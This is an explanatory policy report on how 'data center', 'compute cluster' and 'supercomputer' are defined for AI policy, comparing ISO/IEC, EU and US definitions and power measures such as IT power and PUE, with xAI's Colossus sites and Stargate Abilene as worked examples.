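# Data center, compute cluster, supercomputer: what the terms mean and how they could be defined for AI policy

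## The parts of a data center and the terms in common use

A data center is a place that houses a large amount of computer hardware, together with the power, cooling and other systems that keep it running. Companies build and run almost all large artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, so anyone who wants to measure or regulate the computing behind AI needs terms for these places and the machines inside them. Common terms include "data center", "compute cluster" and "supercomputer", but they have no agreed definitions, and writers often apply several of them to the same site.

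Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a site of this kind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched it on over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. In one story, Fortune (2024) called it a supercomputer and a data center and ranked it first among AI compute clusters. xAI's web page about the site, *Our gigafactory of compute*, also calls it "a single interconnected cluster". The trade press used the word "factory" too, as in Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Supermicro, one of the server suppliers, used the terms "supercomputer cluster" and "AI SuperCluster" in *xAI Colossus*.

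The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and introduced more names for Colossus. The glossary of SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, calls Colossus "our flagship data center". Later, the same document calls it a "supercomputer campus" within "a cluster of high-density data centers", where "cluster" means a group of buildings, not machines. The word "factory" also applies literally, because xAI put the first machines into the shell of an existing factory. *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers, identifies it as a former Electrolux building.

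Some of these labels are advertising. Others fit different layers of the same place, from the chips up to the land.

### From chip to campus

Chips do the computing in a data center. A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose chip. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is more specialised and suits both graphics and AI. Google makes its own AI processor, the TPU. An "AI chip" or "accelerator" is any processor built for AI or well suited to it. Colossus used Nvidia's H100 chips when it opened.

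Chips sit in servers. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry for people who work on AI policy, describes the server as the smallest functional unit of a data center, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. It holds processors, short-term memory and storage drives. Servers sit in a rack, a tall cabinet with a unit that distributes power and a switch that links the servers to one another and to the outside. At Colossus, each rack holds a unit that circulates coolant and eight servers with eight GPUs each, for a total of 64 GPUs (Supermicro, *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*). The first 100,000 GPUs would therefore fill about 1,560 racks.

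A fast network connects racks into a compute cluster, a group of computers that can work on one task. Engineers judge a network by its bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and its latency (how long the data take to arrive). Both matter when thousands of chips share one calculation and have to keep exchanging results. xAI says the network at Colossus has a bandwidth of 2.8 terabits (2.8 trillion bits) per second for each server. Separate connections, usually optical fibre, link the data center to its users over the internet.

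The cluster sits in a building, typically one or two storeys high and about the size of a warehouse. A campus is one continuous site with one or more such buildings. Colossus, now called Colossus 1, occupies the old factory. Its larger successor, a few miles away, had two buildings in use by June 2026 and a third with half a roof, according to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

Electricity reaches a data center from the local grid or from generators on the site. Equipment at the entrance, which at large sites is a substation, lowers the voltage, and a distribution system carries the power to the racks. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts longer than a couple of minutes. Pilz and Heim estimate that the computer hardware uses 70 to 90 percent of the power and that cooling uses most of the rest. The power supply doesn't have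 to be next to the computers. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

Chips need cooling because they turn all the electricity they draw into heat. An advanced AI GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data center CPU, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the racks. Chillers or cooling towers then release it outdoors, the towers by evaporating water. This cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, which Epoch AI uses, together with permits and company statements, to estimate that the computer hardware at Colossus 1 can draw 340 megawatts (MW).

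The Congressional Research Service explains that megawatts have become the main measure of a data center's size because a site can run only as many chips as it can power. However, megawatt figures do not all cover the same equipment.

### Training, inference and operations per second

Training is the process of building an AI model. Computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model captures patterns in the data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training depends most on the network inside the cluster, while inference for the public also needs a fast connection to users.

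The same machines can do both training and inference, and Pilz and Heim report that they typically do. Colossus 1 has already switched from one to the other. xAI built it to train its Grok models, but in May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to take over all of its capacity. The new use is given in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Musk said that xAI had by then moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. A name such as "training cluster" may therefore describe only a machine's current use.

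Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs per second. FLOP/s counts operations on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimal fractions, while OP/s counts operations on numbers of any kind. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 5.46 × 10²⁰ OP/s on 8-bit numbers. A speed figure needs to include the number of bits because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits.

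Because such figures are hard to picture, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, units of one H100 chip's performance. Colossus 1 comes to about 276,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100-equivalent. The actual number of chips is lower because the newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, while the related H200 counts as one. Epoch AI's timeline lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, or 230,000 chips in all.

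### Who owns the building, who owns the hardware and who uses it

A data center may belong, in different senses, to as many as three companies. One may own the building and its supporting infrastructure (the power supply, cooling, backup, security and outside network connections), another may own the hardware, and a third may use the computing. Pilz and Heim distinguish four arrangements, shown in the table, where A, B and C stand for different companies.

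| Arrangement | Building and supporting infrastructure | Hardware | Use of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise data center | A | A | A |
| Colocation data center | A | B | B |
| Cloud provider in its own data center | A | A | B |
| Cloud provider in a colocation data center | A | B | C |

In a colocation data center, customers bring their own servers and rent space, power and cooling. They may rent a few racks in a shared room or a whole building. A cloud provider rents out the computing itself over the internet, and its customers often do not know where the machines are. Pilz and Heim estimated, with uncertainty, that enterprise data centers held 50 to 70 percent of all hardware in 2023 and colocation data centers held the rest. They counted the large cloud companies' data centers as enterprise data centers. Their impression was that large AI compute clusters were mostly in enterprise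 data centers.

The common term "on-premises" is confusing because it covers more than one category in the table. Pilz and Heim use it for any case in which the hardware's owner is also its user. By this definition, a bank with its own servers in a colocation data center computes "on-premises", even though the premises belong to someone else.

Colossus 1 belongs in the third row. SpaceX operates the site, Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business (now SpaceXAI) as owner of the chips, and Anthropic is the user. The deal covers more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The contracts are called "Cloud Services Agreements" in the SpaceX filing, which Manuel (2026) quotes in *SpaceX Files Its S-1*. They cover capacity at both Colossus sites, and Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

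*Data Center*, from the engineers' association IEEE, separates cloud data centers, which offer computing on demand, from managed hosting, in which a provider owns both the facility and the equipment and leases out capacity on contract. By these definitions, an arrangement in which a single customer takes a whole site for three years looks more like managed hosting than a cloud data center.

The owner of the hardware can also be hard to identify, because the company that runs it may lease it from another. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor, the investment firm of a SpaceX board member, under three agreements together worth about $20.2 billion. SpaceX does not state in its prospectus which site the equipment is at. A form with a single field for "owner" would record only one of the two companies involved.

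Users also change faster than buildings do. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had three users: Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centers over time lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in rows for September 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic had any access. The column evidently shows the current user, not the user on the row's date.

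The difference between owner and user matters for export controls. The Congressional Research Service describes reports that AI developers in countries under US chip restrictions used advanced GPUs remotely through cloud providers in third countries, without the chips entering the restricted countries.

### Pilz and Heim's scheme of terms

Pilz and Heim found few standards for the industry's key terms and observed that many are ambiguous because they serve marketing. "Data center" can refer to a room with a dozen servers in an office building or to the largest sites of the biggest technology companies. Pilz and Heim therefore reviewed common usage and tentatively proposed a small set of nested terms. They thought it reasonably likely that they would change their minds about one or more of them.

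Pilz and Heim divide a data center into supporting infrastructure and computer hardware. Since most data centers are small, they recommend including the peak power capacity with the term, as in "a 10 MW data center". The hardware forms one or more compute clusters, which are sets of machines with high-bandwidth connections. They define a supercomputer as a large cluster that can handle demanding work as a unified system. Many people call this a high-performance computing cluster, and Pilz and Heim chose "supercomputer" only because it is more common. They advise writers to state the bandwidth and performance as well.

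An AI compute cluster is a compute cluster with many AI chips and particularly fast connections. Pilz and Heim prefer this term to "GPU cluster", which leaves out TPUs and other chips. They reserve "AI supercomputer" for the largest clusters, those capable of training systems like GPT-4 or PaLM, the leading OpenAI and Google models of the time. This definition requires a cluster both to be among the largest and to be able to train such models. A cluster that could train GPT-4 may no longer meet the first requirement, since Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

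The categories only partly overlap. A supercomputer for scientific simulation may contain few AI chips, and an AI compute cluster may be too small to be a supercomputer. Pilz and Heim point out that the boundaries are also gradual, so no particular number of chips turns a cluster into a supercomputer. An outsider can't easily tell an AI compute cluster from a general-purpose one, since both use similar buildings and servers.

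Reasonable cut-offs for "hyperscale" can differ widely. Pilz and Heim say the word has no good definition, but associate it with the major cloud companies and their data centers above 10 MW. Industry analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service require more than 100 MW, at least 5,000 servers and at least 10,000 square feet.

Colossus 1 fits the scheme fairly well. The data center is the old factory with its cooling towers, substations and chips. The chips and their network form an AI compute cluster, which was large enough in 2024 to be an AI supercomputer. SiliconANGLE made the same distinction when it described a supercomputer in a data center near Memphis. Fortune compared a data center with other companies' clusters, which is valid only if the data center holds a single cluster.

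Company descriptions are less careful. xAI gives the number of H100s in its "single interconnected cluster" as both 200,000 and 180,000 on the same page, and Epoch AI's breakdown lists a quarter of the 200,000 as H200s. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes Colossus 1 as an AI supercomputer "built from the ground up", although its machines are in a converted factory.

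Colossus 2 is harder to classify because sources use the terms differently. Pilz and Heim treat a cluster as part of a data center, which may hold several clusters. SpaceX's glossary describes Colossus II as "data centers" in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, that are "part of" one AI training cluster, so in this usage the cluster contains the data centers. Epoch AI does not distinguish between single buildings and campuses, and counts all of Colossus 2 as one data center.

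## Data center: a room, a building or a campus

Published definitions differ on whether a data center is a room, a building, a campus or a set of buildings several kilometres apart. Epoch AI and SpaceX can therefore give different counts of the data centers at Colossus 2 and both be right. The choice of definition also changes how many data centers a country has and how large the largest ones are.

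### Four definitions and their status

Several standards bodies share the definition in ISO/IEC 22237-1 (ISO/IEC 2021), a standard that two international organisations publish jointly. It defines a data centre as a structure, or group of structures, dedicated to housing, connecting and running computing and telecommunications equipment in a central place. The data centre includes power distribution and environmental control (mainly cooling), with as much backup and security as the desired availability requires. According to two notes, a "structure" can consist of several buildings or spaces, and the boundary of a data centre can lie inside a larger building. The 2021 edition replaced one from 2018 and is still current. Like other such standards, it binds only those who adopt it.

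In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 had a broad definition. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), covered facilities for storing, managing, processing and disseminating electronic information for a computer network. The term included any facility that met three conditions:

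- It consists of one or more permanent or semi-permanent structures, or "a dedicated space within such structure", and operates persistently in a fixed location.
- It houses information technology (IT) equipment, such as servers.
- It actively hosts information and systems that users or other machines reach from elsewhere.

President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, but similar US definitions remain. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites guidance for federal agencies' own data centers that has almost the same three conditions. It also cites the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, which defines a data center as a facility that primarily contains equipment that processes, stores and transmits digital information, and that uses "environmental control equipment" to keep conditions right. The facility can be a free-standing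 structure or part of a larger one.

The EU's shorter definition has been in force since 2022 as part of its energy statistics rules, and the Energy Efficiency Directive uses it too. Under this definition, a data centre is one or more structures that hold, link and run computers and "associated equipment" to store, process or distribute data, or for "related activities". The European Commission's *Reporting requirements on the energy performance and sustainability of data centres* (2023), a study by the consultancies Viegand Maagøe and COWI, warns that the two quoted phrases may be too vague and suggests clarifying them with the standards bodies' wording. The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive already has a text close to the standards bodies' wording, which appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Data centre service*.

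The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which is also in force, sorts data centres into types. An amendment to it was still a draft in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

Epoch AI's definition is a research convention and covers only AI data centers. One or more buildings count as a single data center if they are near each other, run hardware specialised for AI, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Epoch AI sets no hard limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. The buildings don't have to be on the same network.

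### Size, grouping, hardware and ownership

| | ISO/IEC | Executive Order 14141 | EU law | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Current, voluntary | Revoked in July 2025 | In force | In use for its directory |
| Smallest size | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum in the definition | At least one building |
| Several buildings | Can be one data centre | Can be one data center | Can be one data centre, or a campus with several | One data center if close together and under a shared owner or operator |
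| Computer hardware | Included | Housed in the facility | Housed in the structure | Has to include AI chips |
| Whose site | Separate types by operator and customer | No rule | Separate types by operator and customer | Part of the test for grouping |

None of the four definitions sets a minimum in kilowatts or square metres. Most of the companies and officials who commented on the European Commission study accepted that the EU and standards definitions are wide enough to cover any building or container, even a small server room. One commenter raised "digital boilers", servers that also heat water, and the consultants concluded that the word "spaces" in the notes to the standards covers these too. EU law exempts small sites from its reporting scheme through a separate threshold of 500 kW of installed computer hardware.

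Mobile data centers are harder to classify. ISO/IEC recognise mobile and temporary constructions, whereas the executive order's three conditions require a fixed location. But the order did not clearly exclude a data center on a truck, because its definition "includes" facilities that meet those conditions and is not expressly limited to them.

The EU regulation's definitions contain no test for whether a group of buildings is one data centre or a campus with several. An operator files one report for a data centre, even if it consists of several structures. But the European Commission describes a campus as a facility with more than one data centre, each of which needs its own report. An operator of similar buildings on one site could therefore defend filing one report or several. Data centres in different physical locations need separate reports, so buildings several kilometres apart probably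 can't count as one data centre under the EU rules, although they can for Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's rule requires judgement too. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 have the same hardware owner and are a few miles apart, near the 10 km cutoff, and Epoch AI lists them separately. The rule could also group buildings that have no company in common. If buildings A and B share a hardware owner, and B and C share an operator, then A and C may count as part of the same data center.

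The ISO/IEC note is the clearest text on hardware and includes the computing equipment in the data center. The rest of the series covers the building, power, cooling, cabling and security, but not the choice of that equipment. The executive order and the EU definition describe places that house equipment, but do not specify whether the equipment is part of the data center or only its contents. The EU consultants considered naming the equipment in the definition but decided against it because other definitions in their proposal already made clear which equipment counts.

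The answer matters most for a new building that is still empty, which would not have met the executive order's condition of active use. In the EU, by contrast, the draft amendment would let operators volunteer data centres that are still at the design stage.

The executive order's definition does not depend on ownership. ISO/IEC and the EU both distinguish enterprise, colocation and co-hosting data centres. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator provides the servers as well as the building. But ISO/IEC defines colocation and co-hosting data centres as having "multiple customers", while one customer is enough under the EU regulation.

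Anthropic has taken all the capacity at Colossus 1, which would make the site a co-hosting data centre under the EU's definition. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, it has too few customers to be a co-hosting data centre, and the closest type is an enterprise data centre, which serves the operator's "employees and customers". The EU's enterprise type covers only the operator's own needs. A table of "enterprise data centers" can therefore include or leave out Colossus 1, depending on whose definition its compiler used.

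### What "facility" refers to

Most of these texts use the word "facility", but with several meanings. In the executive order, it means the whole data center. ISO/IEC uses it for the "spaces and pathways that accommodate a specific infrastructure", such as the rooms and ducts of a cooling system, so a single data center contains many facilities.

The EU regulation uses "facility" in two ways. In its introduction, a facility is a campus that houses more than one data centre. In an annex, "facility redundancy" means spare capacity in the site and its systems, not in hardware and software. This second sense is close to one that Pilz and Heim mention, in which "facility" loosely means the supporting infrastructure.

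Epoch AI's use of "facility" also varies. It distinguishes the "facility operator" from the "hardware owner", which suggests that the facility excludes the computers. But its figure for "total facility power" includes the power the computers draw. If a company is said to own "a 100 MW facility", readers therefore can't tell whether it owns the chips or whether the 100 MW includes cooling. "Data center", "supporting infrastructure" and "campus" are safer terms than "facility".

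### Five test cases

The table shows how many data centers each definition yields at five imaginary sites. The building with two tenants and the campus both have AI chips and a single operator, while the other three sites have no AI chips.

| Site | ISO/IEC | Executive Order 14141 | EU law | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server closet without its own cooling | Probably 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rented office floor with servers and cooling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
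| Building with two tenants | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Campus of eight buildings | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 1 |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Doubtful | Doubtful | 1 | 0 |

The five sites yield two data centers by Epoch AI's rule and as many as 13 by the broadest reading of the executive order.

Whether a closet of servers counts as a data center depends on whether the definition requires cooling. The ISO/IEC definition includes power distribution and environmental control, and the 2007 US law also requires environmental control equipment, so a few servers in an ordinary closet would probably meet neither definition. They could meet all three of the executive order's conditions, since a dedicated space is enough and no condition concerns cooling. Everyday use of the term also includes closets. The Congressional Research Service, for example, describes data centers as ranging from closets to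 groups of buildings.

Universities and government offices often have several small server rooms on one site, each below a reporting threshold, which raises the question of whether to count them together. One participant in the EU consultation suggested combining all those connected to the same substation. This would set the boundary by electricity supply, which none of the four definitions does.

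A rented floor is a data center under every definition that allows a boundary inside a building. Under the EU regulation, if the building is mainly used for something else, such as offices, the data center's floor area includes only the computer rooms and the space for their supporting equipment. If the offices share that equipment, such as a cooling system, the operator counts a percentage of the equipment's floor space that reflects the power demand of the computer rooms.

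If two tenants share a building, the number of data centers depends on whether the unit is the building or each tenant's space. The EU treats the building as one colocation data centre and the tenants as its customers. Epoch AI also counts one, because the tenants share a facility operator even if each owns its own chips. The ISO/IEC note on boundaries inside buildings and the term "dedicated space" in the executive order would allow each tenant's space to count as a separate data center.

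Whether a cryptocurrency mine counts as a data center depends partly on whether a definition joins its listed functions with "and" or "or". A mine processes a great deal of data but stores and transmits little for anyone else. The EU definition covers "data storage, processing and/or distribution", so processing alone is enough. ISO/IEC, the executive order and the 2007 law all use "and". A mine arguably performs some of each function, because it exchanges records with a network, but it is hardly a typical data center.

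US statistics often count cryptocurrency mines separately from data centers. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4 percent of the national total. The Clean Cloud Act, a 2025 Senate bill, also lists data centers and cryptocurrency mining facilities separately. A mine that converts to AI work can therefore enter the data center statistics without new construction.

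### Why counts of data centers differ

In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers with a capacity above 0.1 MW. Statista reported just under 5,000 data centers, but didn't give its sources or make clear whether the figure included enterprise data centers. The directory Datacenters.com listed about 2,200 colocation data centers, while the analysts at 451 Research counted more than 8,500 in the "colocation and wholesale" segment. If colocation makes up 40 percent of all data centers, as Pilz and Heim assumed, those two counts imply world totals of about 5,500 and 21,250.

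That 40 percent is probably too high. It matches Pilz and Heim's estimate of colocation's share of the hardware, but they also report that most enterprise data centers are about a tenth the size of a colocation data center. Colocation's share of the sites should therefore be much smaller. An estimate for the EU in 2017, which the European Commission study cites, supports this:

| Type of data centre | Number in the EU, 2017 |
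|---|---|
| Enterprise | 60,215 |
| Colocation | 2,215 |
| Co-hosting | 152 |

Here colocation accounts for less than 4 percent. The EU total is also twice Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for the whole world, mainly because it includes tens of thousands of very small sites that their 0.1 MW cut-off would exclude.

The cut-off explains only part of the difference between the counts. The same study cites 451 Research for about 16,000 enterprise data centers in Europe with more than 100 kW (0.1 MW) of installed hardware. Pilz and Heim place a quarter of the world's data centers in Europe, which would be 2,500 to 7,500 of all types. They expected the available lists to miss many smaller enterprise data centers, and companies have little reason to list their own server rooms in a commercial directory. The European figures have a problem too, because the study puts around 55,000 very small data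 centers below 100 kW, and these plus the 16,000 exceed the total in the table.

Some analysts avoid the problem by counting only data centers that fill a whole building. According to the Congressional Research Service, colocation and hyperscale data centers held 74 percent of US servers in 2023. A count of whole buildings thus covers most of the computing but, if the US resembles the EU, leaves out most of the sites.

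More recent counts cover narrower groups of data centers, so they don't update the 2023 world estimates. Epoch AI's directory in 2026 has 96 AI data centers, whose computer hardware can draw 15,100 MW in total, an average of about 157 MW each. The count is small because Epoch AI includes only sites with AI chips, focuses on the largest and counts a group of nearby buildings as one data center. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that ENERGY STAR, a voluntary US efficiency label, had certified nearly 300 data centers, all but one with more than 10,000 square feet of floor space.

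An official US count would need answers from the operators, and these are hard to get. The US Energy Information Administration reported in 2021 that it had received nine responses to a pilot survey of energy use at 50 data centers.

In a guide to hyperscale data centers for IBM, Powell and Smalley (2024) report that Meta has 21 of them, with more than 50 million square feet in total. That averages about 2.4 million square feet each, so these 21 "data centers" are almost certainly campuses. Floor area figures are also ambiguous. Pilz and Heim warn that a published figure may refer to the campus, the buildings or only the space for hardware. The Chinese site that Powell and Smalley call the world's largest, at 10.7 million square feet, includes homes for its staff.

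### Size labels: hyperscale and edge

Pilz and Heim estimated that about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 MW and that about 400 more had 10 to 100 MW. Lowering the cut-off for "hyperscale" from 100 MW to 10 MW would therefore almost quadruple the number of data centers large enough for the label, although not all of them belong to the big cloud companies that people usually associate with it.

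The stricter cut-off may have begun as a description. Powell and Smalley attribute the minimum of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet to the market research firm IDC, and list "over 100 MW" separately as the energy draw. The Congressional Research Service presents all three as requirements, but a site could easily meet the server and floor space minimums and still fall far short of 100 MW. According to Pilz and Heim, a server with eight H100 chips has a power capacity of 10.2 kW, so 5,000 of them would need about 51 MW before cooling, and ordinary servers need much less.

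Labels for smaller sites are no more consistent. Powell and Smalley offer a scale that they describe as unofficial, and the European Commission study has another, based on installed computer hardware:

| Powell and Smalley | Power | European Commission study | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 100–150 kW | Server room | Under 50 kW |
| Small | 1–5 MW | Very small | 50–250 kW |
| Average | Around 100 MW | Small | 250 kW–1 MW |
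| Hyperscale | Over 100 MW | Medium | 1–2 MW |
| | | Large | 2–10 MW |
| | | Very large | Over 10 MW |

A 20 MW data center, which Pilz and Heim considered typical of new construction in 2023, is "very large" on the European scale and between "small" and "average" on Powell and Smalley's. Their figure of 100 MW for an average data center is probably a mistake, because they also say such a site has 2,000 to 5,000 servers. That would mean 20 to 50 kW per server, two to five times as much as the H100 server uses.

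"Hyperscaler" has a further ambiguity because it can mean either the data center or the company that runs it. Powell and Smalley avoid the word for this reason. The distinction matters because the company may do some of its computing in leased space, in buildings that are not hyperscale. An industry expert told Pilz and Heim that Microsoft often uses colocation data centers when it expands into new regions.

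"Edge" describes location more than size. An edge data center is close to its users so that data arrive quickly, for example for high-speed trading or the control of autonomous vehicles. The Congressional Research Service describes such sites as smaller than other cloud data centers but gives no cut-off. Pilz and Heim mention "micro" as an alternative name, and Powell and Smalley limit a micro data center to ten racks and roughly 100 to 150 kW. Their micro category, however, includes the server room of a single company or a remote office, which may not be meant to provide fast service to the public. In the EU consultation, some participants wanted the reporting threshold set at 50 kW because they expected more edge sites of that size. Since "edge" has no agreed limit in kilowatts, anyone counting edge data centers needs to state both a maximum size and how close to users a site must be.

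## Supporting infrastructure and what a megawatt figure measures

A megawatt figure for a data center may describe the computer hardware, the whole site, its power plant or its connection to the grid. These quantities can differ by 40 percent or more, and announcements often don't specify which one they give. The differences depend on whether each piece of equipment counts as hardware, supporting infrastructure or neither.

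### Where supporting infrastructure begins and ends

Cooling towers and diesel generators are clearly supporting infrastructure and servers are clearly computer hardware, but other equipment is harder to classify. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025), the final proof of a standard published in January 2026, distinguishes the two categories in detail. It covers power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy use of its computer hardware, so it has to specify what counts as hardware.

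Executive Order 14141, since revoked, instead used a separate term, "AI infrastructure", to cover AI data centers, the power generation and storage procured for data centers, and the transmission facilities built or upgraded for them. A power plant could therefore be AI infrastructure without being part of a data center.

| Equipment | PUE standard | Executive Order 14141 |
|---|---|---|
| Network switches between servers | Computer hardware | Inside the data center |
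| Backup batteries in the building | Supporting infrastructure | Inside the data center |
| Large battery plant next to the building | Supporting infrastructure, if within the site's boundary | AI infrastructure, as storage |
| Substation built for the site | Depends on the position of the meter | AI infrastructure, probably as transmission |
| Gas plant on the site | Counts as a source of electricity | AI infrastructure, as generation |
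| Power line built for the site | Usually outside | AI infrastructure, as transmission |

The PUE standard counts network switches as hardware, along with servers and storage. It also counts fans and pumps inside a rack as hardware, so at Colossus 1 the unit that circulates coolant in each rack would be hardware, while the cooling towers outside would be supporting infrastructure. An operator could lower its PUE by moving fans from the room into the racks, even if this saved no energy.

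The substation is a borderline case because the standard includes transformer losses in a data center's total energy use, but that total is usually measured at the utility's meter. It includes the substation's losses only if the meter is on the grid's side of the substation.

For a gas plant, the standard counts the electricity produced but not the fuel burned, so the plant's efficiency does not affect the PUE.

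Colossus 2 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a power plant is "on site". In May 2026 it had no utility power, according to the data center tracker Cleanview, and got all its electricity from the turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The PUE standard allows a boundary based on "spatial and logical considerations", which could include or exclude the turbines. The executive order's term, "AI infrastructure", avoids the problem because it covers a plant procured for a data center wherever the plant is. The term is therefore useful for questions about pollution or permits, which concern the plant as much as the computers.

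The order that revoked it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), instead lists "Covered Components", which include transmission lines, substations, gas turbines and backup power as well as chips, network switches and data storage. This suits an order meant to speed up permits for all of them, but it does not separate hardware from supporting infrastructure. The order's threshold for a data center project is 100 MW of "new load", with no rule on where to measure it.

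### IT power, facility power and other measures

Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas, is a useful example because several kinds of power figures for it are public. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centers. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

| Measure | Meaning | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | The most that the computer hardware can draw | 824 MW |
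| Facility power | IT power plus cooling, conversion losses and other supporting infrastructure | About 1,180 MW |
| Grid connection | The most that the site can take from the grid | Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW |
| On-site generation | The most that the site's own power plant can produce | 360 MW |
| Average use | Energy used over a period, divided by the length of the period | Perhaps 700 to 940 MW |

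The figures for IT power and the substations come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The on-site generation figure is the size of the gas plant that Crusoe obtained a permit for, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The range for average use is based on Epoch AI's general finding that large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

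A substation's rating does not have to match the facility power. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, although it estimated that together they can draw about 294 MW. The gas turbines could supply the difference.

Backup capacity is the power that generators and batteries can supply if the main source fails. Operators often install enough diesel generators to cover peak demand, and air quality permits often list these generators, so analysts can use the permits to estimate a facility's power. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

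The European Commission's regulation defines two measures of IT power. The "installed information technology power demand" is the sum of the nominal power demand of the hardware in the computer rooms. The "rated information technology load" is the most hardware load that the power and cooling systems can support. In a half-empty data center, the rated load could be twice the installed demand. Operators report the installed demand, but if they can't determine it, they may use the rated load, provided they indicate which one they used.

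Outside estimates have the same ambiguity. An analyst who counts chips estimates installed demand, while one who counts cooling units estimates something closer to the rated load. At a new site, installed demand can lag the rated load by months. For example, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter* forecast that the site would have capacity ready for chips that xAI had not yet raised the money to buy.

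### PUE and peak PUE

PUE began as a metric of The Green Grid, an industry group. ISO/IEC define it as a data center's total energy use over 12 months divided by its hardware's energy use over the same period. If a data center uses 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year and its hardware uses 100 GWh of that, the PUE is 1.2. A value close to 1 means almost all the energy goes to the hardware.

A data center's PUE depends on where the operator measures the hardware's energy use. Category 1 of the standard allows measurement at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that bridges short outages. Category 3 requires measurement at the hardware itself. If a data center uses 120 GWh in total, and 100 GWh leave the UPS but 3 GWh of that turn into heat in the wiring and equipment before reaching the servers, its PUE is 1.20 in category 1 and 1.24 in category 3. The European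 Commission's regulation normally requires the category 1 method. ISO/IEC recommend a more precise category for any PUE of 1.15 or lower, where small losses matter more.

PUE does not measure how well the hardware uses its energy. A server that runs all year without doing useful work adds to the hardware's energy use and so improves the ratio. The standard prohibits using PUE to compare data centers, because the weather, the level of backup and how much the hardware is used all affect it.

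Epoch AI's "peak PUE" is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, whereas annual PUE is a ratio of energy used. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon. It expects peak PUE to be somewhat higher than annual PUE because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Google's data centers had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025. At that ratio, 100 MW of IT power would require 109 MW of facility power, compared with 120 MW at Epoch AI's peak PUE for hyperscalers. Annual PUE is the right figure for estimating a year's electricity use, but a grid operator has to plan for something like the higher peak figure.

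### From chips to megawatts

If the number and type of chips are known, anyone can estimate a site's power with a short formula. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used this one for most of the systems in a dataset of large AI machines:

Peak power = chip power × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

Chip power is the manufacturer's figure for the most power a chip normally draws under heavy use. Server overhead covers the other hardware, such as CPUs, network switches and storage. For 100,000 H100 chips, the steps are as follows:

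| What the figure covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 100,000 × 700 W | 70 MW |
| All computer hardware (IT power) | 70 MW × 2.03 | 142 MW |
| Whole data center (facility power) | 142 MW × 1.10 | 156 MW |

The chips draw slightly less than half of the IT power. Multiplying a chip count by the data-sheet wattage therefore underestimates the site's power by more than half.

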